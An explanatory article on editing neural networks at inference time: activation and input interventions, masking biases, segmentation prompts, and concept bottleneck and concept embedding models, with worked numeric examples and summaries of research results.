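# Human interventions on neural networks during inference, and formal accounts of when they succeed

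## What it means to intervene on a network while it runs

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long chain of simple arithmetic to turn an input into an output, such as an X-ray image into a disease grade or a piece of text into the next word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each step combines its inputs, until the outputs fit a set of examples. During inference, people run the trained network on new inputs without changing its weights.

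A person can still change a network's output during inference, either by altering the input or by altering a number the network has computed on the way to its answer. Both changes are interventions. A radiologist who sees that a model has labelled an artifact in the image as a bone spur can correct that one finding and have the model grade the knee again. A researcher can set a single unit inside a language model to zero and see whether the answer depended on it.

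### The forward pass and where to cut it

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and typically applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Each run computes new activations, using weights that are the same for every input.

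Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the forward pass as a recursion. The input is layer zero, a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Each later layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer's activations are the output, y = a⁽ᴸ⁾.

A single cut through this chain is usually enough. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is everything before the cut and g is everything after it. The intermediate value is z = h(x) and the output is ŷ = g(z). The cut can go between any two layers. The running example in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) is a three-step network with H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). A cut after the first step leaves f₂ and f₃ in g, and a cut after the second leaves only f₃.

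Some networks come with an obvious place to cut. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, meaning properties with human names such as "bone spur present", and then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. There h outputs the predicted concepts, ĉ, and g is the label predictor that turns them into an answer. (The letters are swapped in the work that revived this design, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*: they write f(g(x)), with g as the first half.)

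Once the network f is cut into h followed by g, intervening means computing z = h(x), replacing z with another value z′, and computing g(z′). Intervening on the input means replacing x with x′ and running all of f. The new value may depend on the old one, so adding something to z counts as an intervention, as does overwriting it.

Joshi and colleagues borrow a notation from causal inference and write do(h := h̃) for fixing an internal value while "leaving the remainder of the computation intact". The second half of that matters a lot. For a fixed input and a fixed edit the network's calculation is deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes, so any difference between the edited run and the unedited one comes from the edit. (A chatbot's wording can still vary, because the software usually draws each word at random from the probabilities that the network outputs.)

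The edited value also has to feed into the answer. Koh and colleagues describe a network that outputs concepts and an answer side by side from the same input. Overwriting its concept outputs doesn't change the answer, because the network doesn't use them to compute it.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a toy network that reads two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and grades a knee as "severe" if its score is above zero and "mild" if it is below. It has two hidden units:

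- z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- z₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- score = 3z₁ − z₂

For the input (2, 1), the first unit is 1 and the second is 2, so the score is 3 − 2 = 1 and the answer is "severe". If we run the same input but overwrite z₁ with 0 before computing the score, the second unit is still 2, since it depends on the input and not on z₁. The score becomes 0 − 2 = −2, and the answer changes to "mild".

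| Run | z₁ | z₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 1), no change | 1 | 2 | 1 | severe |
| Same input, z₁ overwritten with 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | mild |
| Same input, z₁ overwritten with 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | severe |
| Input changed to (2, 2) | 0 | 3 | −3 | mild |
| Input (2, 1), weight on z₁ changed from 3 to 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | mild |

The third row shows that the result can depend on the replacement value. Any value of z₁ below ⅔ flips this answer, and any value above ⅔ does not. Suppose 0.8 is the unit's average over many other inputs. Someone who replaced the unit's value with zero would then conclude that the answer depends on the unit, while someone who replaced it with the average would not.

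For this reason, researchers use several standard replacement values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies four of them to neurons in small language models, including Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B: zero, the neuron's average over a separate set of prompts, its value on some different prompt (resampling), and its value on a deliberately chosen prompt (patching). All the edits act at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model produces its answer. The paper measures their effect on the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In one test, the correct answer is "Scar" and the wrong one is "Simba", an intermediate step on the way to "Scar". The answer counts as flipped when the edit lowers the margin by more than its original size, so that "Simba" scores higher. By that measure, zeroing has a large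 effect in the toy network, where the margin falls from 1 to −2, a drop of three times its starting value.

### What a person can change

Joshi and colleagues list four kinds of target for an intervention: the input (for instance, the wording of a prompt), the activations of a layer, learned features, and the weights. Researchers use learned features because raw activations can be hard to read one number at a time. They learn a map from the activations to new coordinates in which structure may be easier to see, then make the edit in those coordinates.

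Input edits are the easiest to make and the least selective. Changing x₂ from 1 to 2 in the toy network also produces "mild", but it moves both hidden units, and we can't distinguish the two effects from the output. An activation edit can move z₁ alone, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots normally lack.

Activation edits also differ in how much of the network's computation they override. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* calls setting a neuron to zero a "hard" intervention, because the new value doesn't depend on what the network would have computed. A "soft" intervention replaces a group of units' calculation with a simpler formula whose result still varies with the input.

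Weight edits are a different subject, although Joshi and colleagues include them in their general notion of an intervention. Their examples are ROME, a method for rewriting a fact that a language model has stored, and LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. A weight edit persists across inputs, whereas overwriting an activation affects only one run. In the last row of the table, the weight on z₁ changes from 3 to 0, and for the input (2, 1) the result is the same as overwriting the unit with 0. The next knee has the input (3, 0), which gives z₁ = 3, z₂ = 2 and a score of 7, plainly "severe". Overwriting the activation for the first knee leaves this result unchanged. Changing the weight turns it into −2 and "mild", so the edit alters the result for a patient the editor never looked at.

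Editing an activation can have the same effect as editing a weight. If a developer overwrote z₁ with 0 on every run, the outputs would be identical to those of the network with the changed weight, for all inputs. The difference is that the activation edit has to be applied again on every run, so people can make it for one case, or only under some condition, and stop without having to restore anything.

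### Overruling the answer instead

The simplest way to correct a wrong answer is to replace it with the right one. Laguna and colleagues grant that a specialist could do this, but they reply that the relation between the concepts and the answer is often nonlinear, and the user may not know what it is.

The strength of this reply depends on the task. Koh and colleagues study two tasks, the first of which is identifying birds from 200 possible species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Many people can see that a wing is not black but cannot name the species, so they can correct the attribute and use the model's g to predict the species. The reply is weaker for the second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The ten concepts in that dataset are features such as joint space narrowing, which radiologists assess themselves and use directly to set the grade. A radiologist who can correct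 the concepts could presumably assign the grade without help.

Intervening is therefore useful when a user can judge some intermediate fact but not the conclusion. However, g may not respond sensibly to the corrected value, a risk that overruling avoids.

### Changing an output and testing a component

People intervene on a network either to improve its output or to learn how it works, and the same edit can serve either purpose. The radiologist, for example, wants a better grade, while a researcher who zeroes a neuron will often make the output worse on purpose to learn what that neuron contributes.

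Koh and colleagues edit a model's concept values for two purposes. Correcting mistaken concepts at test time is meant to raise accuracy, and changing a concept to see how the predicted grade responds is meant to explain that grade. If setting the joint-space value to normal turns "severe" into something milder, the grade depended on that value. Both kinds of edit change a value inside the model, not the knee itself. In their hypothetical example, swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis, but replacing a wrong swelling value in the model with the true one can still improve the predicted grade.

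In most work on language model internals, the purpose of intervening is to learn how the model works. *pyvene* (2024) describes a software library for such experiments. In one of its examples, the model processes "The capital of Spain is" while the software swaps in activations from two other prompts, "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". The resulting output matters only as evidence of what information those activations carry.

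*Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes two kinds of test, interchange interventions and concept erasure. An interchange intervention replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from a run on another input, to test whether that state plays the causal role that a hypothesis assigns to it. Concept erasure removes the information about an attribute, then tests whether the attribute can still be recovered from what remains.

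A successful edit supports a narrower conclusion than people tend to draw from it. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a language model declines a request. Finding activations that predict refusal shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate, this shows that editing there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which a simple model could read a property from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

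### The word "intervenability"

Intervenability, the usual name for how open a system is to such changes, was a term in data protection before it appeared in research on concept models. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), in a report for the European Union's network and information security agency, trace it to a 2009 proposal that added unlinkability, transparency and intervenability as privacy goals alongside the standard security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rost (2010), in *Die Neuen Schutzziele*, a talk from the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, defines intervenability (*Intervenierbarkeit* in German) as designing procedures so that the people affected can effectively exercise their rights. Among other measures, he recommends keeping cases separable, so that an intervention in one does not spread through the whole system. The difference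 between an intervention that stays within one case and one that spreads is close to the difference between editing an activation and editing a weight.

Later writers quote the English definition of intervenability from Hansen (2012), *Top 10 Mistakes in System Design from a Privacy Perspective*. She defines it as the ability of anyone involved in processing personal data to interfere with that processing, for the purpose of "corrective measures and counterbalances where necessary". Meis and Heisel, in *Understanding the Privacy Goal Intervenability*, turn this into software requirements, such as letting people withdraw consent or have their data corrected. They treat transparency as a precondition, since people can't use an option they don't know about. Danezis and colleagues include manually overturning an automated decision in their list of mechanisms. In data protection, intervenability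 therefore includes overruling a system's answer, whereas researchers working on concept models use the word more narrowly.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) uses "intervenability" in that narrower sense. It attributes three aims to Koh and colleagues: interpretability, predictability and intervenability. Intervenability here means the ability to improve a prediction by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. The paper cites no data protection work, so the word may well have arisen independently in the two fields. It argues that models which learn concepts and answer jointly fall short on all three aims. The argument about intervenability is thin, because Margeloiu and colleagues ran no interventions of their own and relied on a figure from Koh and colleagues. By 2023 the term was familiar enough that *A Closer Look at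 the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues) uses it in passing for experts correcting concepts at test time.

The December 2023 tutorial *Robust Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2023) draws on both histories. It defines intervenability as "the amenability of neural network decisions to human interventions" and discusses it in terms of privacy (quoting Hansen), causality, interpretability and benchmarking, which includes tests that use an algorithm to blur an image or change its brightness. This is the broadest of the definitions, and it gives no way to compare how intervenable two networks are. *pyvene* uses the word even more loosely, calling any network an "IntervenableModel" if the library has wrapped it so that a user can edit its activations, whether or not the edits help. Laguna and colleagues instead measure intervenability as the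 average fall in a model's prediction loss when someone edits its concepts.

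## Changing the input

Anyone who can run a network can change its input. People do this by covering part of an image, adding something to it, clicking on it, or rewriting text that the network reads.

### Masking part of an image

To mask an image, a user picks a region and overwrites its pixels, usually with black, grey or the average colour of the dataset. The network then recomputes every layer. If the prediction changes, the user concludes that it depended on the covered region.

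Users can also mask parts of the input that mislead the model. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tests this on classifiers that have learned shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training images but aren't part of the task. Masking the shortcut regions often preserved or improved performance, while masking regions needed for the task lowered it.

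A user can't remove pixels from an image, only replace them, and the network processes the replacement as part of the picture. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant patches, the prediction flips to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Someone who took this flip at face value would conclude that the covered patches were evidence of a tumor. The errors are systematic, in this case towards "healthy", so Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and intact images.

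The size of the masked cells also matters. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, masking random cells of a 56 × 56 grid sometimes caused a severe drop that masking cells of a 16 × 16 grid did not, perhaps because finely speckled images look less like the training data. A drop after masking therefore means little until someone compares it with the drop from a random mask that covers the same area with cells of the same size.

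Vision transformers allow a cleaner edit. They process an image as separate patches, so the software can drop a patch instead of painting over it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows eight masked images that ResNet-50, a network of the older convolutional type, misclassifies, labeling a panda a soccer ball and a corgi a doormat. Transformers that discard the masked patches still classify all eight correctly. The architecture doesn't help unless the software drops the patches. The brain-scan network is also a vision transformer, but Sridhar and colleagues painted its patches black.

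They also propose a linear correction that needs only the model's output scores. It transforms the scores z for a masked image into Wz + b, with W and b fitted so that the result matches the class the model predicted for the intact image. This reduced the bias about as well as remedies that need more computation, such as retraining. However, the fitting target stays the same even when a random mask covers the tumor, so the correction pulls the scores towards the original answer even where the evidence for it is gone.

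### Adding or strengthening a feature

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of changing a concept in a concept bottleneck model. In "confirmation" the user corrects the predicted concept, and in "manipulation" the user edits the raw input to toggle the concept. For example, if a model that screens skin images misses the dots on a lesion, the user can digitally enhance the dots until the detector picks them up.

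After a manipulation, the whole model runs again, including the detectors for all the other concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues use the same formula for confirmation and manipulation, representing each as a change to a selected subset of concept values. This is exact for confirmation but an idealisation for manipulation, because darkening the dots could also change the output of the detector for streaks.

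Adding a feature can reveal a dependence that masking can't. Suppose a network recognises horses partly by the absence of stripes. Covering parts of a horse photo won't show this, because there are no stripes to cover, but painting stripes on the horse will. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept and are inhibited by its presence. Its explanation maps for unmodified images show little or no sign of this inhibition, which appears once someone inserts the concept.

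### Clicking points for a segmentation model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines objects in an image. The user clicks inclusion points inside the object and exclusion points outside it. The photo stays the same and the image encoder doesn't receive the clicks, so the encoder's output doesn't change. Only two smaller parts have to run again. A prompt encoder turns the clicks into vectors, and a decoder combines these with the encoded image to draw an outline. The user checks the outline and adds clicks until it seems good enough.

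*Benchmarking Human and Automated Prompting in the Segment Anything Model* (Quesada, Fowler and colleagues, 2024) compared people's clicks with six automated strategies on 16 sets of images, from dogs and buses to polyps and seismic sections. It scored each outline by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true outline divided by the total area the two cover. The automated strategies scored 29% lower on average, but much of that gap comes from the weaker ones. The best strategy, which places points at cluster centres, averaged about 0.68 against 0.78 for people, or 12% lower.

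Both the strategies and the annotators had information about the true outline. Five of the six strategies draw their inclusion points from it. *Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025), a tutorial that uses these data as a case study of interventions that go wrong, reports that the annotators saw their IoU score and could then add or remove points. It also reports that they worked by trial and error, placed too many points, and used strategies that made the outline worse.

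Inclusion points matter more than exclusion points. Giving the automated strategies the human inclusion points raised their scores by 36.3% on average, while the human exclusion points lowered them by 2.4%. The seismic images don't fit this pattern. For salt domes, people scored 0.84 and the cluster strategy 0.59. Replacing only the cluster strategy's exclusion points with human ones lowered its score to 0.57, and replacing only its inclusion points lowered it to 0.49. The human points beat the cluster strategy only when both kinds were used together.

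### Editing a description

Some classifiers never see the image at all. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, have a multimodal language model write several captions for each image, and software strips out the names of the classes. A separate text classifier then predicts the class from the captions alone. A user who edits a caption reruns only this classifier, and no visual information can reach the answer by another route. (A prompt to a chatbot is also a text input that people can edit, although some of a language model's possible activation states correspond to no prompt, and in other systems people give feedback on highlighted words instead of rewriting the text.)

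To test such edits, Cagliyan and colleagues took the test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. They added one phrase to each caption and ran the same frozen classifier again. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points:

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 41.7% | 55.5% |

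Cagliyan and colleagues need to know the right answer to choose the phrase, because it is the top-ranked concept of the image's *true* class. They also already know that the phrase pushes the classifier towards that class, because they rank phrases by how far the classifier's score for a class falls when they erase the phrase from training captions. The procedure doesn't require the feature to be visible in the image.

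The experiment therefore shows that the classifier responds to its captions in the expected direction, although 44% of the bird images were still misclassified even with the favourable phrase. It doesn't show how much a person who can't name the bird would gain by noticing a detail the captions left out, such as a red wing patch. Adding the top phrase of a *wrong* class, as a comparison, would show how easily a mistaken edit misleads the classifier.

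### Judging an edit by the edits not made

A user who masks one region learns what that edit does, and nothing about the many others they could have made. AlRegib and Prabhushankar propose to measure a chosen intervention by the interventions not chosen, using the law of total variance. The published version, by Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, is:

V[y] = V[E(y|S)] + E(V[y|S])

Here y is the prediction, S is the edited image, V is the variance and E is the average. (The left side is V[y] in the published paper, as in the standard law, but V[y|S] in the tutorial slides.) The first term is how much the average prediction varies with S. The second is the variation that remains once S is fixed, due to everything S does not determine.

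Take a made-up network that gives a probability that a dog is a bull mastiff, based on its jowls and its snout. A user can cover either, both or neither, and we count the four cases equally:

| | Snout visible | Snout covered | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jowls visible | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Jowls covered | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Here S is the choice about the jowls. The first term is the variance of the two averages, 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.0625. The second term is the average of the two variances in the last column, 0.025. They add up to 0.0875, the variance of all four probabilities. Testing only the jowls accounts for 71% of this variance and misses the 29% that depends on the snout.

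Prabhushankar and AlRegib apply this to heat maps, which highlight the pixels that led a network to its prediction. The usual test of a heat map covers everything outside the highlighted region and checks whether the prediction survives. They argue this test accounts for only the first term. The test also favours larger highlights, since these leave more of the image visible. In their bull mastiff example, a popular method called GradCAM highlights the jowls more than the snout, although the snout also matters for telling breeds apart. The second term is supposed to detect such omissions.

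Trying every edit to compute that term is infeasible, because an image cut into just 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible masks. VOICE narrows the set by using contrastive explanations, which are heat maps that show why the network predicted one class rather than another, such as bull mastiff rather than boxer. For each rival class, it traces a loss comparing the predicted class with the rival back through the network to find the pixels that separate the two. It includes only rivals with a probability above 0.00001, and a network with 1,000 classes needs at most about 1,000 maps. VOICE then maps the explanation's uncertainty by computing the variance across these maps at each pixel.

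I think the step from the formula to the method is looser than the paper suggests.

The formula motivates VOICE, but the method can't be derived from it. The formula's second term is a variance of predictions across edits, whereas VOICE computes a variance of heat maps without editing any image.

The evidence for this method is empirical. On 500 ImageNet photos, Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured how far each heat map overlapped with its uncertainty map. The overlap was greater for wrong predictions than for right ones in 22 of 24 combinations of network and explanation method. For the network VGG-16 with GradCAM, it was 0.39 for right predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. Both exceptions came from the Swin Transformer, and one of them reversed when the comparison counted only brighter pixels, so the result depends partly on a threshold. High overlap does not always indicate an error, since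 it also occurred for one unfamiliar image that the network classified correctly. The method works only with explanations based on gradients, and it needs full access to the network.

*Interventionist Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) applies the same decomposition to point prompts. This follows the formula more closely, because the alternatives are prompts that different people actually placed, and the variance is taken over the resulting outlines. When used to choose among seven prompts for a seismic section, the uncertainty identified the best one 34.66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. It can be used to rank existing prompts, but not to decide where to click.

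### When an edit comes too late

A user can remove a cue from the image, or let the network process the image and then remove the cue at a later layer. *Inference Dynamics* tests how late the second option still works, using pairs of images that differ in one cue. In Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of the training birds appear against their usual background of land or water, the cue is the background. In UrbanCars, it is the background or a second object.

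The network processes both images of a pair. The experimenters then rerun the original image and, at one layer, overwrite the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run. They repeat this for each layer and compute a score they call withdrawability:

W = (original score − score after overwriting) / (original score − score for the cue-free image)

All scores are for the class the network first predicted. W = 1 means the overwrite had the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and W = 0 means it had no effect.

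In 86% to 93% of the pairs, W eventually fell and stayed low, which the paper calls evidence lock-in. Lock-in began at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture, which is around the seventh block of a twelve-block transformer. It probably happens because layers mix information from different places. The paper also tracked how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location, and in 80% to 89% of pairs this share declined before W did. So in some layers the cue has begun to spread but a local edit still works.

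The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed. Here, "removed" means that someone overwrites only the cue's original location in a late layer, and the influence of a cue that was in the picture persists after this edit. A cue removed from the picture before the run cannot influence the classifier, and W is measured against such a cue-free run. Overwriting the *whole* layer with activations from the cue-free run would remove the influence at any depth, because everything after that layer would be identical to the cue-free run.

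For local edits, the best layer came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of cases. Editing there made accuracy on the hardest group of images 6 to 9 points higher than editing at the best layer after lock-in. The best depth also varies from image to image, so the paper introduces a small trained add-on that chooses a layer for each one and fills in cue-free activations. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but someone still has to mark where the cue is. On Waterbirds, the add-on raised accuracy on the hardest group from 75.8% to 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for the best single layer.

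Removing the cue from the input did worse, at 85.7%, and lowered accuracy on images where bird and background agree from 98.1% to 93.0%. The paper cites this as a reason to edit inside the network. But its measure of leftover cue influence was 0.36 for this edit, and would have been zero if the edited images had matched the cue-free reference images, so they must have differed. The poor result may therefore be due more to the quality of the image edit, as with masking, than to the choice of layer.

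*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from early masking on the same dataset. Given the true outline of each bird, a model that masked the background at the input reached 97.2% on the hardest group, compared with 84.0% for one that masked late features. By the later layers, the features at the bird's location already carry information about the background.

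Their own system works without true outlines. A first stage divides the whole image into parts, and a second stage classifies the image from the selected parts alone, with the other patches dropped instead of painted over. A user who notices in a few images that one part always captures a distracting object can exclude that part from every later run. The excluded patches never enter the second stage, so their content can't spread through its layers.

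## Correcting the concepts a model predicts

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a clinician can enter "dots present" for a skin image directly. If the clinician digitally enhanced the dots in the image instead, the model would still have to detect them.

### Training the two halves

A CBM consists of a concept encoder h, which outputs the predicted concepts ĉ, and a label predictor g. Koh and colleagues build a CBM by taking an ordinary network, resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and training each unit to match its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer. After training, the model predicts the concepts itself.

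Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones, and the task loss measures how far the answer is from the right one. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

- **Independent** training fits h to the concept labels and, separately, fits g to predict the answer from the *true* concepts.
- **Sequential** training fits h first, then fits g to predict the answer from the concepts that h outputs.
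- **Joint** training fits both at once, minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

With λ near zero, joint training amounts to training an ordinary network. With a very large λ, it approaches sequential training.

This choice affects interventions because a user corrects a concept by replacing its predicted value with the true one, and only independent training fits g on true concept values.

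### Entering a correction

After the encoder predicts the concepts, a person overwrites the ones that look wrong, and only the label predictor runs again. The other concepts keep their predicted values.

Suppose a model computes an arthritis grade as 2 × spur + 1 × narrowing. For one knee it predicts 0.2 for spur and 0.3 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 0.7. A doctor sees a clear bone spur and sets the spur value to 1. Narrowing stays at 0.3, and the grade becomes 2.3.

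Now suppose the encoder outputs 0.5 for every knee with a spur and 0 for every knee without one. Sequential training would give spur a weight of 4, because 4 × 0.5 produces the correct contribution of 2. The model grades knees correctly without intervention. But when the doctor replaces 0.5 with the true value of 1, the grade becomes 4.3, which is above the scale's maximum of 3.

Another problem arises with yes-or-no concepts, for which the encoder outputs a logit ℓ that can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e⁻ℓ) turns the logit into a probability, but in Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, g takes the logits themselves as input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a user who is certain that a wing is black can't enter that certainty, because a probability of 1 corresponds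 to an infinite logit.

Koh and colleagues work around this by using the logits that the encoder outputs for that concept across the training images. They set the concept's logit to the 95th percentile of those values if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. If the 95th percentile is 2.2, the model receives a probability of about 0.9 even when the user is certain that the concept is present.

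The rule seems least reliable for rare concepts. The bird dataset includes attributes that occur in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the images. For those attributes, the 95th percentile falls roughly at the low end of the values for images that have the attribute, so the value used for "present" may indicate its presence only weakly.

Independent training avoids the issue, because g learns from zeros and ones. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model in which g takes probabilities as input. Corrections worked better with this model, but the error without correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

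### The X-ray and bird experiments

Before any correction, the three kinds of CBM did about as well as an ordinary network on X-rays and somewhat worse on birds. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction is, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | X-ray error, in grades | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
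| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In the intervention experiments, software replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset, and no radiologist or birder took part. For X-rays, it always corrected concepts in the same order, starting with the one that had helped most on a separate set of images. Other research studies better ways to choose which concepts to correct. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which is consistent with it being the only one to learn from true values.

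In one jointly trained model, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly *raised* the error. This model was trained with λ = 0.01, which heavily favoured predicting the grade over predicting the concepts, and its concept units did not match the concepts they were named after well.

A second result is harder to explain. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, even though task and concept accuracy before intervention were similar. A mismatch between predicted and true values can't be the whole reason, because the effect also appeared in independent models. The paper leaves the cause open. One guess is that radiologists combine findings in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce, and that this becomes the main source of error only once the concepts are right.

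They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well interventions will work. Someone choosing between two models by accuracy alone could easily pick the one that responds badly to corrections. The only way to tell is to make some corrections and measure the result.

Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after several corrections. The software picked groups of related concepts at random and corrected each group together, so one query about wing colour corrected every wing-colour concept.

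Both experiments probably overstate how well the method works. The bird labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label. A "true" concept value therefore describes the species rather than the bird in the photo, and each correction gives the model noise-free information about the species it has to predict. The X-ray data have a milder version of this problem. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded the concepts only for people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset has zeros for everyone else. Some of the zeros used as corrections therefore came from the grades rather than from anyone's reading of the image.

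### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Koh and colleagues left eight rare findings, including cysts, out of their model because there were too few examples to learn from. A radiologist who notices a cyst therefore can't enter it. If the grade depends on a finding the model doesn't predict, correcting all the others won't fix the grade.

A concept set is complete if the input holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this condition as

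I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

where Y is the answer, X the input and C the true concepts. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows C. When it is clearly above zero, the set is incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles from a list without "scales" is in this position. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real datasets are too, since concept labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a task will need.

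The loss of accuracy can be large. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an independent CBM with only 22 concepts for the bird task identified the right species 47.6% of the time, while a model that also had a path around the concepts reached 73.3%.

Such a residual path gives the label predictor a second input, so it computes g(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of features the network learns without concept labels. Koh and colleagues had already suggested this for incomplete concept sets, but they recognized that the extra features may encode the same concept the user is trying to correct. If ψ(x) implies "no spur", entering "spur" on the other path gives g two conflicting inputs, and the correction may have little effect.

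*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tested "hybrid" concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which put unlabelled units next to the concept units. The hybrids were accurate without corrections, but correcting their concepts barely changed their accuracy. Once several concepts were set to their true values, even plain CBMs were more accurate than the hybrids.

The model that scored 73.3% is also a hybrid, with 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concepts, but it responded well to corrections. Its training added a penalty for wrong answers given when all the concepts were set to their true values. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM was with all 22 concepts corrected.

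### Choosing between two vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept as a vector of, say, 16 numbers instead of one, and has no separate path.

For each concept the network computes two vectors from the input: c⁺, to use if the concept is present, and c⁻, to use if it is absent. A small scoring function reads both and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives a mixture:

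ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Say that for one bird photo the two vectors for "black wings" are c⁺ = (4, 1) and c⁻ = (0, 3), and the model predicts p = 0.1. The label predictor then receives the mixture (0.4, 2.8). If a user sees that the wings are black and sets p to 1, the label predictor receives (4, 1) instead. For a different photo, c⁺ might be (3, 2). Because the "present" vector varies between photos, it can hold more than whether the wings are black, which is how a CEM makes up for concepts that aren't on the list.

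To prepare the label predictor for corrections, training sets each concept's p to its true value with a probability of 25%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this step RandInt. The model responded less to corrections when trained without it.

CEMs matched or beat ordinary networks in accuracy. On a celebrity photo task, where six concepts have to separate 256 classes, they were about 5 points better than a network trained without concepts. On one synthetic task, they beat CBMs with single-number concepts by up to 45 points. Incomplete concept sets explain only some of the gains. One of the tasks is XOR, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but the label predictor in these experiments was linear, and a linear function can compute XOR from richer vectors but not from two numbers.

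Corrections also worked. With RandInt, they helped CEMs more than they helped the hybrids, and the corrected CEMs outperformed the single-number CBMs. All these models predicted concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy again did not show how much interventions would help.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also simulated users who enter wrong concept values. A CEM lost little accuracy after a few such mistakes, while CBMs that represent each concept as a single number lost more. This is probably because even the wrong vector in a CEM is computed from the image and still carries information about it.

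### Taking the input out of the correction

The same property is a weakness when the image is unlike anything in the training data. A user can choose c⁺ over c⁻, but the network computes both vectors from the image, so both may be poor, and the user cannot supply a better one.

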